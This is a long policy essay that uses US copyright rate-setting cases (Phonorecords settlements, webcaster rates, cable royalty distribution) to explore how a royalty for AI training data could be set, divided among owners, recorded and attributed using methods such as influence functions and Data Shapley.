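A company may have to fight just to take part in a rate case. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords (Phonorecords V)*, the docket for the current case on song rates, shows that the streaming services jointly asked the judges to exclude Global Music Rights, which licenses performances of songs. Global Music Rights withdrew in April 2026.

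Staying out of a rate case can hurt the users who pay the rate as well as the owners who receive it. A2IM, the association of American independent record companies, did not join Phonorecords IV, the case over song royalties for 2023 to 2027. When the larger companies agreed to a higher rate, A2IM complained that its members would bear a disproportionate part of the increase. According to the Copyright Royalty Board, A2IM conceded that it should have petitioned to take part. It joined the next case and signed the settlement.

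### One songwriter and the frozen rate

A settlement that the Board adopts binds even people who never heard of the talks. They may comment on it, but the judges can reject a lawful settlement as unreasonable only if a participant in the case objects.

In May 2021 the publishers' association and a Nashville songwriters' association agreed with Sony, Universal and Warner to keep the royalty for songs on records and downloads at 9.1 cents per song until the end of 2027. Over three rounds, the Copyright Royalty Board received 23 sets of comments from outsiders, all opposed to the agreement. Monica Corton, an independent publisher, calculated the royalty on a ten-song vinyl album that sold for $25 to $50. The full royalty was 91 cents, but under the usual contract the record company paid three-quarters of that, or 68 cents, and the songwriter kept half of the 68 cents, about 34 cents.

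The only participant who objected was George Johnson, the songwriter who had represented himself in the appeal over Phonorecords III. The judges denied his first motions because they were not proper motions and suggested that he file a comment instead. They accepted a later filing that arrived four minutes after the midnight deadline. If Johnson had not paid his $150 fee, the judges could have struck out unlawful terms but could not have rejected the freeze as unreasonable.

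Commenters argued that the sellers and buyers were largely the same companies, since Sony, Universal and Warner own both publishers and record labels. Suppose the three groups sell 70 per cent of all records and own 70 per cent of the songs on them, and their publishers keep half of each royalty, as in Corton's example. If the rate rises by a cent, the groups' labels pay 70 cents more for every 100 song copies the industry sells. Their publishers receive 70 cents more but pass 35 to songwriters. The groups lose 35 cents overall, so they have reason to keep the rate low.

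The settling parties replied that no publisher would accept a below-market rate and extend it to its sister label's competitors. The judges had found a similar argument persuasive in Phonorecords III. But on the figures above, a lower rate costs the groups about 10 cents in publishing income from other labels' records and saves them much more on their own labels' records.

This time the judges wrote that "Vertical integration linking music publishers and record labels raises a warning flag". They also noted that the rate had not changed since 2006, and that the association and the labels had signed a side agreement on late fees and licensing whose value nobody could establish. The judges withdrew the settlement in March 2022.

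The record companies then asked whom the rejection protected. The statute lets the judges decline a settlement "for participants that are not parties to the agreement". A narrow reading could have freed Johnson from the 9.1-cent rate but kept it for every songwriter who had stayed out of the case. The judges referred the matter to the Register of Copyrights. A week later the same parties filed a new settlement at 12 cents with yearly adjustments for inflation, the companies withdrew their request, and the judges told the Register that the question might be moot. The new rate took effect in 2023.

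Johnson's objection helped raise the rate by 32 per cent, but he did not have to prove what the right rate was. Proving it would have taken economists and access to the labels' accounts. The settling parties chose the 12-cent rate, and the judges accepted it over his further objection.

### The same dispute in 2026

In June, the publishers' association NMPA, the same allies and two new ones, A2IM and the Music Artists Coalition, filed the *Motion to Adopt Settlement of Statutory Royalty Rates and Terms* (2026), which asks the judges to keep the 2022 formula until the end of 2032. They cite the adjustments for inflation, support from most of the market and the chance to avoid "costly and uncertain litigation". The Copyright Royalty Board (2026) invited comments and objections until 10 August.

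Johnson and three other participants on the owners' side have not signed. The motion describes them as having "declined to join". The Songwriters Guild of America's *Objection to Proposed Subpart B Settlement* (2026) answers that the settling parties did not show them the terms before filing, so they had nothing to decline.

The Guild also warns that the royalty would drop back to 12 cents in January 2028, and The Trichordist has raised the same alarm. The motion doesn't seem to have that effect. The formula multiplies 12 cents by the rise in consumer prices since November 2022, and the motion would keep it as it is. With the price indexes that Newsroom America reports, the rate for 2027 is

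12 × 337.511 / 298.012 = 13.6 cents

If prices rise by 3 per cent over the following year, the rate for 2028 will be 14 cents. It would fall only if prices fell.

The Guild's other complaint is stronger. The 12 cents restored the 2006 value of 9.1 cents only at late-2020 prices. By the end of 2022, after two years of high inflation, restoring that value took 13.6 cents. A formula that had started at 13.6 cents would give about 15.4 cents in 2027 and stay about 13 per cent above the proposed rate in every later year. The Society of Composers & Lyricists has therefore asked for about 15.6 cents in 2028.

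The settlement makes it harder to find out who is right. Its signatories have promised not to offer evidence against it or demand documents from one another unless the judges reject it. Three songwriters, Helienne Lindvall, David Lowery and Blake Morgan, point out in their comment that this leaves the judges with almost no record on which to find the rate reasonable. If the judges reject the deal only for some people, the labels may propose any rate they like for those people. A songwriters' group that won its objection could then face a full hearing against all three major labels, which it could not afford at the start.

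Wealthy parties avoid hearings too. Music Business Worldwide reports that in Phonorecords IV, the streaming services and publishers settled their part of the case about ten months after filing their first proposals. Both sides had good reason to settle after the long dispute over Phonorecords III, but each also knew that the other could pay for a hearing.

### Taking the argument to Congress

A party that loses before the rate setter can try to change the result through the legislature. In 2002 the Librarian of Congress set the internet radio rate at 0.07 cents a play. At that rate, a station with an average of 1,000 listeners, each hearing 15 songs an hour, would owe about $92,000 a year, more than many hobby stations earned. Congress responded within months with the Small Webcaster Settlement Act, which let SoundExchange charge small stations a percentage of their revenue instead.

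The pattern repeated on a larger scale after the Board's first decision in 2007, which would have raised the same station's bill to about $250,000 by 2010. Webcasters stopped their music for a day in protest and urged listeners to contact their representatives. Congress passed Webcaster Settlement Acts in 2008 and 2009, which gave SoundExchange a limited time to negotiate rates with groups of webcasters. Those rates then replaced the Board's.

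Pandora got its discounted rate by settling with SoundExchange. For 2010 it paid the greater of 25 per cent of revenue or a little under 0.1 cents a play, which was about half the Board's rate. SoundExchange also had reason to settle, because it would have collected nothing from services that closed.

Legislators can correct a rate setter who has misjudged what small users can pay, as they arguably did for the hobby stations. But appealing to legislators also favours whoever can mobilise the most people. Pandora had millions of listeners it could ask to write to Congress. The largest AI developers each have hundreds of millions of users, and could tell them that a royalty would make their chatbot worse or more expensive. Authors and musicians have also lobbied effectively, as the Australian government's retreat from a copyright exception shows, but photographers and programmers have a much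 smaller public following.

### Who appoints the judges

Losing parties have also challenged the judges' authority to decide. The most important challenge came from the Intercollegiate Broadcasting System, an association of college radio stations, in a dispute over a minimum fee of $500 a year. The Librarian had appointed the judges, but the constitution requires the President to appoint the most senior federal officials with the Senate's consent. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the judges were such officials because the Librarian could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect of duty.

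The court fixed the problem by striking down that protection. Once the Librarian could dismiss the judges freely, they counted as lower officials whom the Librarian could lawfully appoint. New judges reconsidered the case and again chose $500, and the court upheld their decision in 2015. The stations gained nothing, but every judge since then has set rates knowing that the Librarian can remove them.

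This mattered less while Librarians stayed in office for many years. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, and the White House and the Library then disagreed about who was in charge. The Copyright Royalty Board has lacked a permanent chief judge for about as long. It announced one interim chief in April 2025, and by the following January another, Trevor Jefferson, had taken over. According to the Board's *Recent Announcements* (2026) page, the Library, rather than a Librarian, appointed him. A party unhappy with a rate he helped to set could argue that nobody with the proper authority had chosen him. The college stations' case suggests that such an argument can undo a decision even when the rate was reasonable.

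Judges who set rates for training data would face the same pressure from the start. The government that would appoint the members of India's proposed committee also wants to attract AI companies. Fixed terms and protection from dismissal would help. The Board lost its protection from dismissal under American constitutional law, which does not apply in India.

### Authors, photographers and programmers against developers

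In a case about training royalties, a few developers would pay most of the money, so each would have a lot at stake. They would also hold most of the evidence: their revenue, their training data and the results of any tests in which they trained a model without a particular kind of work.

News publishers could partly match them, since they have trade associations and the largest are already paying for lawsuits. But the see-saw effect gives a newspaper group that also sells current articles to chatbots little reason to fight over the rate, so the owners with the most money for economists could care least about the result. Book authors have guilds and some collecting societies, though they often share the societies with their publishers. Photographers are more scattered, and many of the largest picture agencies now sell AI tools themselves.

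Programmers are in the weakest position. Much of the code that AI developers train on sits in public collections whose contributors chose open licences and never expected payment, and no established society collects for them. If a government created one, its largest members would probably include Microsoft and Google, which own a great deal of code and also train models. If they dominated the society, its settlement with AI developers would have the same companies on both sides, which is the defect the judges found in the 9.1-cent freeze.

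Small developers could be absent as well. Suppose the established companies agreed with the owners on 2 per cent of revenue and a minimum of $5 million a year. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would owe the minimum, which is half its revenue. An established company with $1 billion in revenue would pay $20 million, so it would have no reason to object to the minimum.

A law for training data should therefore let anyone who would be bound by a settlement object to it, even if they didn't join the case. It should also require the settling parties to disclose their side agreements and any company that is on both sides of the settlement. These rules would cost almost nothing, and the disclosure rule would have exposed most of what troubled the judges in Phonorecords IV.

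### Ways to make the contest fairer

The most direct remedy is to pay for an advocate from the royalties. Half a per cent of a $1 billion annual pool is $5 million a year, or $25 million over a five-year term, enough for a serious case. An illustrator who received $10 a year would contribute five cents. SoundExchange already does this for recordings. California instead makes its utility companies reimburse consumer groups whose evidence contributed substantially to a decision on prices. Reimbursement pays only for useful work, but groups have to find the money first, so it suits established organisations better than new ones.

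The advocate would need to be independent of the largest owners. If a society's board chose the advocate, the members with the most votes could settle early, on terms that suited them. Small owners would also agree on wanting a higher rate but not on how to divide the money. Illustrators and programmers, for example, would each want a larger share, so one advocate could not represent both on the division.

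Peters said the Copyright Office had considered letting poor parties join the old panels for free, but the other participants would have had to pay their share of the costs and would certainly have objected. Taking owners' share from the royalties avoids that objection. Small developers' share would have to come from taxes or from larger developers, who would also object.

Some countries and courts also employ their own experts. American federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, though they seldom do, and the Copyright Board of Canada has economists on its staff. In Phonorecords III, a neutral economist could have run Marx's and Watt's models with each other's assumptions and reported why their answers differed. Ruwe notes that Congress removed a limit on the American Board's staff size in 2019, partly to speed up its decisions.

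A neutral expert would still bring assumptions. Strickler thinks most disagreements between economists in these cases come from honest differences about how the market works, not from what the parties pay them. The expert's report would have to reach the parties early enough for them to challenge it, because the appeals court sent Phonorecords III back partly for lack of fair notice. But a neutral expert would matter most when one side had no expert of its own, which is when an ordinary hearing works worst.

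The default rate, which applies when nobody argues for a different one, also affects who needs to spend money. If it is low, owners have to pay to prove that it should be higher, whereas a high default leaves developers to produce the evidence. Suppose the law set 3 per cent of revenue unless a developer showed that the works were worth less. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would save $100 million a year by proving that the right figure was 2 per cent, so it would have a strong reason to open its records and run the tests that no owner can run. A high default would be hard on developers too small to pay for those tests, so it should apply only above a certain revenue.

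Governments can also limit the argument itself through final-offer arbitration, in which each side names one rate and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. The Australian news code that Sims designed uses this method. Supporters say it leads both sides to make reasonable offers, because an extreme offer is likely to lose. Google and Meta signed deals with publishers before any case reached an arbitrator, so the code gives evidence about the threat of arbitration but not about the rates arbitration would produce.

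How reasonable the offers become depends on how much the parties know about the arbitrator's views. Suppose both sides think the arbitrator's preferred rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 5 per cent, and that the arbitrator will pick the nearer offer. If owners ask for 5 per cent and developers offer 1, each side wins half the time and the average rate is 3 per cent. If the owners ask for 4 instead, they win whenever the arbitrator prefers a rate above 2.5 per cent, which happens 62.5 per cent of the time, but the average rate falls to about 2.9 per cent. The owners therefore do better by staying at 5, and by the same reasoning the developers stay at 1.

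So the offers could be as far apart as the highest and lowest proposals in Web IV. They would be closer in a mature market, where both sides could judge fairly well from earlier contracts what the arbitrator would accept. For a first training royalty, final-offer arbitration would mostly save hearing costs and make the result something like a coin toss. On $10 billion of revenue, the two outcomes would be $100 million and $500 million a year. A large developer could afford either. An association of authors that could not risk the low figure would ask for less than 5 per cent to improve its chance of winning, and its members would earn less on average.

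## Dividing a royalty pool among owners

A rate setter that gets the total right still has to decide how much each owner receives. The closest precedent is cable television, where a company also pays one sum for a mixture of works whose owners have little in common.

Section 111 of the US Copyright Act lets a cable system relay broadcast stations from outside its area. Large systems, which supply more than 90 per cent of the money, pay a percentage of their subscription receipts for each distant station. One station may carry a baseball game, an old film, the local news and a church service on the same day, and one payment covers them all. The Copyright Royalty Board therefore splits each year's fund among eight kinds of programme, and then splits each kind's share among the owners who claim it.

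Congress did not set a standard for dividing the royalties. The Board and its predecessors settled on "relative marketplace value", meaning what each kind of programme would have earned compared with the others without a compulsory licence.

### The cable money for 2010 to 2013

In the Copyright Royalty Board's *Distribution of Cable Royalty Funds* (2019), the judges divided four years of payments. The owners of music and public radio programmes had settled, which left six groups in dispute. Their experts relied mainly on three kinds of evidence.

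One method was to survey the buyers. The sports leagues hired a research firm, Bortz, which telephoned cable executives and asked what percentage of a fixed budget they would have spent on each kind of programme. Bortz left out cable systems whose only distant stations were public or Canadian, and conceded that this made the public and Canadian shares too low. The owners of films and syndicated series hired another firm, Horowitz, which ran a similar survey that included those systems.

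Gregory Crawford, an economist who testified for the commercial stations, used a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with several others. He compared the royalties cable systems paid with the minutes of each kind of programme on the stations they carried, allowing for differences such as a system's size. This gave him a value for an extra minute of each kind, which he multiplied by the number of minutes to work out each kind's share of the royalties. Suppose a minute of sport is worth 20 cents and a minute of a series 2 cents (invented figures). A station with 1,000 minutes of sport and 15,000 minutes of series then carries $200 worth of sport and $300 worth of series, so sport gets 40 per cent of the money for about 6 per cent of the time.

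Jeffrey Gray, an economist for the film and series owners, used data from the ratings company Nielsen to estimate how long people had watched each kind of programme.

These are the percentages each method gave for 2013, with the judges' award:

| Kind of programme | Bortz survey | Horowitz survey | Regression | Viewing | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live team sports | 37.7 | 35.3 | 38.0 | 4.8 | 36.1 |
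| Films and syndicated series | 27.3 | 28.7 | 20.3 | 45.1 | 19.3 |
| Public television | 6.2 | 15.4 | 20.5 | 33.3 | 19.5 |
| Commercial stations' own programmes | 22.7 | 9.5 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 15.3 |
| Canadian programmes | 1.2 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Religious programmes | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.3 |

(The Horowitz survey put another 7.4 per cent on other sports programmes.)

The judges gave the viewing figures no weight. Cable systems pay for programmes that attract and keep subscribers, and time spent watching is a poor measure of that. On the 25 largest cable networks, which buy programmes in an ordinary market, live team sports took up about 1 per cent of the hours and 3 per cent of the viewing but nearly 23 per cent of the spending. In Gray's figures, infomercials ranked above live team sports in three of the four years. His data also left out all distant viewing of WGN America,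 the most widely relayed station. He submitted a correction two weeks before the hearing was due to start, but the judges refused it because it came with a new analysis.

Other economists explained why a small audience can be worth more to a cable company than a large one. People who watch comedy repeats on a distant station would probably have watched something similar on another channel, so the station brings the company no new customers. A viewer who can't find a certain kind of programme anywhere else may subscribe because of it.

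The judges still accepted that viewing was relevant, and in earlier cases they had used it to divide money among owners of the same kind of programme. Similarly, a count of uses may be a fair way to divide royalties between two novelists but not between novelists and newspapers.

Erkan Erdem, the economist for the owners of religious programmes, objected to the regression because a statutory formula fixes what cable systems pay, so the payments can't show what the systems would have paid in a market. The judges replied that systems still choose which stations to carry, and that those choices reveal what they value. The regression's estimates were also imprecise. The judges' reasonable range for sport in 2013 ran from 30.1 to 45.9 per cent. On a fund of $214 million, the size of the 2023 fund, that is a difference of nearly $34 million.

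The judges started from the regression. They raised the share for religious programmes from 0.5 to 4.3 per cent and the Canadian share from 4.6 to 5.5 per cent, then cut the other four by about 5 per cent each to offset these increases. They called the increase for religious programmes modest, though the new share was more than eight times the old one. They cited surveys and testimony about the programmes' niche appeal, but gave no formula for arriving at 4.3 per cent.

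The next decision, the Copyright Royalty Board's *Distribution of Cable Royalty Funds* (2024), divided the royalties for 2014 to 2017, and a similar step may have undone it. Law360 reports that the D.C. Circuit threw out the division because of how the Board's judges had carried out a final step in setting the shares. In the Board's decision, sport's share of the main fund fell from 36.1 per cent for 2014 to 11.4 per cent for 2015, probably mainly because WGN America, which had carried many of the games, became an ordinary cable channel at about that time. Shares of a training pool could shift as abruptly if developers changed what they trained on.

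### Years of waiting

Owners received half of the 2010 cable money in September 2012. The rest was held until the judges published their decision in February 2019, and then it still had to go through the second step, the division among individual claimants. The process sometimes takes far longer. The Copyright Royalty Board (2015) did not announce the final division of the 1999 money for religious programmes until March 2015.

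Early payments reduce the harm. According to the Allocation Phase Parties' *Motion for Partial Distribution of 2023 Cable Funds* (2026), which the main claimant groups filed in August, the 2023 fund holds $214.3 million. The groups asked for 40 per cent of it immediately, divided according to the 2015 to 2017 shares, which were then still under appeal. Each group has to promise to return any excess over its final share.

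That promise can be hard to enforce. In July 2026 the Copyright Office's licensing division gave several groups twelve days to return alleged overpayments, with interest, from cable and satellite funds going back as far as 1999. Broadcasters and music societies answered in a joint motion (Interested Parties, 2026) that nobody had shown them the order. They said that the music societies' alleged overpayment from one small fund was nearly ten times what the societies had received from it over the whole period. According to the motion, this happened because the groups had divided the money under confidential settlements, so the office had to guess who had received what.

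A training fund could pay large publishers early on the same terms, but it couldn't realistically recover $10 from each of a million bloggers. So it would have to keep a reserve and pay small owners only when their shares were final. It would also need its own record of every payment, including payments under private settlements.

### Which cable methods would work for training

The cable surveys are the easiest method to adapt. A rate setter could ask the people who choose a developer's training data how they would split a fixed budget among books, news, code and pictures. If the royalty is a percentage of revenue, the developer pays the same total however owners divide it, so it has less reason to distort its answers than it would in a case about the rate. But there are only a few large developers, while the cable surveys could draw on hundreds of cable systems. A developer that owns a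 social network or a picture library would also gain from a high share for that kind of work.

Crawford's regression would be harder to copy. It worked because different cable systems carried different mixtures of programmes and paid different amounts. Under a blanket licence for training, every developer would pay the same percentage whatever it trained on, so the payments could not be used to estimate the value of each kind of work.

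India's plan to split the money by each class's share of the training data resembles dividing the cable fund by minutes. The result depends on the unit used to measure the data. An hour of compressed video can take up a gigabyte, about as much as 2,000 books stored as plain text. If the form counted bytes, film companies would receive nearly all the money paid by any developer that trained on video.

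### Simple rules for a small pool

Many schemes divide the money by something easy to count instead of estimating each work's value. The Bartz settlement pays about the same for each book. The American song licence pays by the minute once a song is longer than about five minutes. Britain's Public Lending Right pays authors for library loans of their books, which it estimates from a sample of libraries.

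Suppose a fund has $10,000 to divide among four owners. A novelist has written 5 novels of 100,000 words each, a local newspaper has published 800 articles of 500 words each, a poet has written 100 poems of 100 words each, and a tax adviser has written 95 blog posts totaling 90,000 words. The total is 1,000 works and a million words. To measure use, the fund samples 1,000 occasions when a chatbot looked up one of these works to answer a question. The newspaper accounts for 600 of these lookups, the tax blog for 375, the novels for 20 and the poems for 5.

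| Owner | Equal payment per work | Payment by length | Payment by sampled use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | $50 | $5,000 | $200 |
| Newspaper | $8,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Poet | $1,000 | $100 | $50 |
| Tax blogger | $950 | $900 | $3,750 |

The novelist earns a hundred times more under one rule than under another for the same work. Equal payment favours people who publish many short pieces, payment by length favours books, and payment by sampled use favours those whose work answers the questions people ask. The newspaper does well under all three, so a large publisher would have less reason than the poet or the novelist to fight over which rule is chosen.

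Sampled use looks the most like a market measure, but it counts what the chatbot looked up, not what the model learned in training. A model may have learned a good deal about dialogue from the novels even if no one asks about them. Estimating what it learned from each work requires attribution methods, which are much harder.

Each rule also gives owners a reason to change what they submit. If the novelist registers each of the 30 chapters in every novel as a separate work, the novelist's payment under the equal split rises from $50 to about $1,310. Because the pool is fixed, the increase comes from the other three owners, including about $1,000 from the newspaper. A minimum length prevents some of this splitting. VG Wort, a German collecting society that pays authors for web pages, requires an ordinary text to have at least 1,800 characters and a minimum number of recorded visits a year.

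Some schemes set aside part of the money before dividing the rest among owners. French law reserves a quarter of the revenue from its levy on recording media and devices for cultural projects, such as festivals and training for performers. In 2013 the EU's highest court accepted an Austrian rule that sent half of a similar levy to social and cultural institutions, provided that the institutions benefited the people entitled to the levy. The Public Lending Right instead redistributes money by capping each author's payment at £6,600 a year.

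A cultural fund is cheap to run because nobody has to trace owners or measure use. It suits the many works that would earn less than it costs to send the payment. Open Future's fixed share for libraries and similar institutions is partly meant to support their work looking after much of the public material that models train on. But a committee chooses who benefits, and an author whose books a developer used heavily may get nothing from the cultural fund.

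### Royalties without an owner

Songs are among the best-documented works in copyright. Most commercial recordings carry a standard code, and professional publishers register what they own. Even so, when the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) began work in 2021, streaming services transferred to it about $424 million in song royalties they could not match to an owner.

A match can fail because a recording's data doesn't identify the song, because two writers have registered different spellings, or because the writers' claims to one song add up to 120 per cent. Sometimes only one of three co-writers has registered, so the collective can pay out a third of the money and has to hold the rest.

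The collective could have begun dividing the unclaimed royalties by market share in 2023, but it has put that off until 2027 while it looks for more owners. Publishers that receive the money must pass at least half to songwriters. Publishers hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on the collective's board, and those with large market shares will gain from every song that nobody claims.

Unmatched royalties are a minor problem in music, because the MLC matches most of the money to its owners, but they could be the largest part of a pool for web text. Suppose a fund collects $100 million and finds the owners of works that earned $10 million. If it divides the other $90 million by market share, a publisher whose works earned $2 million gets another $18 million. The publisher would receive ten times what its works earned, mainly because anonymous forum users had not registered.

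Other rules for unclaimed money would avoid this windfall. Under Britain's scheme for works whose owners cannot be found, the government may spend unclaimed fees on social, cultural and educational purposes after eight years. Returning the money to developers would mean they paid only for works with known owners, but it would give them a reason to keep poor records. Leaving the decision to a collecting society is risky. In 2017 Australian newspapers reported that the Copyright Agency, which collects from schools, had put about A$15 million collected for authors into a fund to campaign against changes in copyright law.

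Although forum users would still get nothing, spending unclaimed money on cultural projects is probably the best of these choices for text, provided that the fund waits a few years and publishes a searchable list of works it has not matched to owners.

### Copies and machine-made works

The web contains many copies of the same text. Newspapers print identical agency reports, and some sites exist only to republish other people's articles. Google researchers found in 2021 that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a public collection of web text for training models.

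Copies distort the division unless the fund can recognise them. If a copying site takes all 95 of the tax adviser's posts and the fund pays for each copy, the site and the adviser both get about $868 under the equal rule. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, but the copy they keep may be the one on the copying site. A fund that divides the money using a list of web addresses would then pay the copier.

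Machine-made works are a bigger danger, since anyone can produce them in any quantity. Suppose a newcomer to the small pool has a chatbot write a million words for a few dollars and puts them online. If a developer trains on them and the fund pays by length, the newcomer takes $5,000 and everyone else's payment halves. The developer has no reason to object, because it owes $10,000 either way. A fee per word would at least make the developer pay for the machine-made text, giving it a reason to filter that text out.

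In a 2024 music royalty case, federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs and automated accounts to play them billions of times, which earned him more than $10 million in royalties. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) had noticed the pattern and stopped paying him in 2023.

Under American law, text written entirely by a machine has no copyright and therefore earns no royalty, but machine authorship is hard to prove. Detection software sometimes mislabels both human and machine writing, and a person who edits a machine's draft may own part of the result. A fund could limit wrongful payments by requiring claimants to prove their identity, capping what a new account can collect, and looking closely at anyone who registers thousands of works in a month. These checks would also slow down honest claimants, such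 as a newspaper that registers its archive.

### What developers would have to record

A collecting society can't match works to owners unless it knows which works the developer used. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a European Commission form. For models released earlier, companies have until August 2027. The table compares the form with what a fund would need.

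| Record | Why the fund needs it | What the EU form asks for |
|---|---|---|
| A fingerprint of each text, meaning a short code computed from its words | To find the work wherever the copy came from | Nothing |
| Web address and date of each download | To trace owners who have not registered, and to check whether the page was public | The names of the largest 10 per cent of the web domains used, or fewer for small companies |
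| Length of each text | To pay by length | The total for each type of content, in very wide ranges |
| How often training repeated each text | To avoid paying equally for a text the model saw once and one it saw ten times | Nothing |
| Licences and purchases | To keep works with a private deal out of the pool | Whether the developer has licensed data from owners, not the terms |
| Machine-made training text | To avoid paying for it | Whether the developer used it, and the models that produced it |

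A large newspaper could use India's proposed form to confirm that a developer used its site. The form would do little for the tax adviser, whose blog is almost certainly outside the largest 10 per cent of domains, and it includes no count that could be used to divide money among owners. A California law in force since January 2026 also requires developers to publish only a general description of their training data sets. India's form would provide enough information to divide money between classes of work, but not among the owners within a class.

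Keeping proper records would cost a developer little if it started before training. Ten trillion words at 500 words a page is 20 billion pages. A record of 200 bytes per page is enough for a fingerprint, a date, a length and a shortened address, and the full set would take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. The fingerprint has to tolerate small changes, because an exact code would not match a copy with one comma altered.

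Developers would object that the mixture of their training data is a trade secret, but they could give the fund a record of it in confidence, as record companies and webcasters give their contracts to the Copyright Royalty Board. The fund could compare that record with the fingerprints of registered works and tell each owner only which of its own works a developer had used.

Confidential records still wouldn't identify every owner if a developer trained a model on another model's answers. The developer's record would name only the other model, so the owners of the books that model learned from wouldn't be counted. If the other model's developer had also filed a record, the fund could treat those answers as having the same mixture of owners as that model's training data.

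Royalties are also hard to divide for older models, which India's plan covers too, because their developers may not have kept a list of what they downloaded or filtered out. The central body would probably have to divide these royalties using a substitute for that list, such as a sample from the public web collections that most developers are known to have used.

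## Measuring what one work contributed to a model

Attribution estimates how much a given work influenced a model or one of its answers, whereas even a complete record of the developer's training data would show only which works it used. Every method relies on a comparison with a hypothetical model trained without the work, but only the most expensive method involves actually training that model.

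### Removing a work and retraining

The developer trains one model on all the works and another on all but one, then compares them. If v(N) is the performance of the model trained on all the works, the contribution of work i is

v(N) − v(N without i)

Researchers call this the leave-one-out score. Performance can mean a test result or the probability that the model gives to a particular passage.

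If a training run costs $100 million, measuring one work's contribution by retraining the model without it costs another $100 million. Part of any difference between the two models is also due to chance, because even runs on the same data produce slightly different models when the software sets the starting numbers at random and shuffles the texts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls full retraining intractable in most practical settings and uses it as a check on only four test passages.

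Researchers therefore retrain small models, mainly to check methods that need less computation. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) presents a method for large language models, but its retraining check uses GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The check compares the method's predictions with results from 100 versions of GPT-2, each retrained on half of a small text collection.

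### Influence functions

An influence function uses only the finished model to estimate the effect of removing a text from the training data. For any text, software can calculate how quickly the model's error on that text changes as each of the model's numbers increases separately. The list of these rates of change is the text's gradient. If a training text and an answer have similar gradients, learning the text also made the answer more likely.

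Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the standard formula. In simpler notation, the influence of text d on answer q is

g(q) · H⁻¹ · g(d)

Here g(q) and g(d) are the two gradients. H, the Hessian, measures how quickly the slopes of the training error change as the model's parameters change. Dividing the text's gradient by H gives an estimate of how much the parameters would differ if the model had been trained without the text.

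A model can be as simple as one number, the average of its training data. If the data are 2, 4 and 9, the number is 5. Removing the 9 changes it to 3, but the influence function, which extrapolates from the slope at 5, predicts 3.67. With thousands of examples, the prediction would be almost exact.

The calculation is much harder for language models. For a model with four billion parameters, H has 16 quintillion entries, too many to store. Methods such as EK-FAC, LoGra and TRAK replace H with much smaller approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but developers usually stop before that.

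### Data Shapley

Data Shapley applies the Shapley value, the average value a participant adds over all the orders in which participants could join, to training data. The value of a set of works is the performance of a model trained on it. Ten works form 1,024 possible sets, and an exact calculation needs a training run for each.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, add two other objections to retraining. The scores are unstable because training is partly random, and they describe the training procedure on average rather than the particular model that a developer sells. Their alternative follows one training run. A model trains in many small steps, each on a batch of texts, and at every step a text in the batch earns

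learning rate × g(test) · g(text)

The learning rate is the size of the step, and g(test) is the gradient of a test passage. A positive result means the text reduced the model's error on the passage. The text's score is the sum of the results over all the steps.

The formula assumes that error changes linearly at each step. On GPT-2 its estimate was usually within 10 per cent of the true change, and a version that needs more computation was within 4 per cent. With enough memory, the simple version takes no longer than ordinary training.

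Wang and colleagues found that a training text received substantial credit even when the test passage was a complete rewrite of it on the same topic. About 16 per cent of a widely used training collection had negative scores, and GPT-2 trained faster and performed better without that portion.

The simple version has drawbacks for royalties. It scores each text in a batch as if the others were absent, so it misses overlap within the batch. It also requires someone to choose the test passages before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) compares two in-training scores with Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders, on a model with 125 million parameters. Around one training step, the older score had a correlation of almost −0.2 with those values, slightly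 worse than no relationship.

### A royalty share for each answer

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed using the Shapley value to divide the royalty on each model output among copyright owners.

The rule compares a baseline model, trained only on public-domain material, with models that add each possible combination of owners' works. The value of a combination S for an output x is

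v(S) = log [ p(x after training on S) / p(x from the baseline) ]

where p is the probability that a model produces x. The rule then works out each owner's Shapley value from these figures, counts negative values as zero, and divides each owner's value by the total to get its share.

Suppose a chatbot writes a passage about a football final. Training on a newspaper makes the passage 64 times as likely as it was under the baseline model, training on a sports blog makes it 16 times as likely, and training on both makes it 256 times as likely. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers are 6, 4 and 8. The newspaper adds 6 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, an average of 5. The blog adds 4 or 2, an average of 3. If the passage earns 30 cents in royalties, split in proportion to these averages, the newspaper gets 18.75 cents and the blog gets 11.25 cents.

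Wang and colleagues tested the rule on art, logos and text. They trained an image model on about 80,000 artworks, none by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso or Rembrandt, and then fine-tuned it on different combinations of those painters' works. The rule gave the largest share to the painter whose style the generated picture resembled. When they asked for a blend of three styles, the rule credited the painters whose styles were blended.

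The text experiment used a small language model and five collections, including medical abstracts, Wikipedia and the proceedings of the European Parliament. On a medical passage, the abstracts scored highest, full medical papers also did well, and the parliamentary proceedings scored below zero.

The logo test exposed a weakness in the rule, which divides the whole payment however small the contributions are. The owners were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, and the researchers asked for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which none of them owned. The four shares came out nearly equal. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the rule avoids lopsided payments, but the rule would also pay each company about a quarter of the royalty when its logo had little to do with the result. A working scheme would need to pay nothing when the total contribution falls below a set minimum.

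The rule requires 16 models, including the baseline, for four owners and more than a million for twenty. Wang and colleagues expected it to work best with a handful of owners. They warned that very small sources would earn little and that their shares could be noisy, and suggested sampling transactions to reduce the work.

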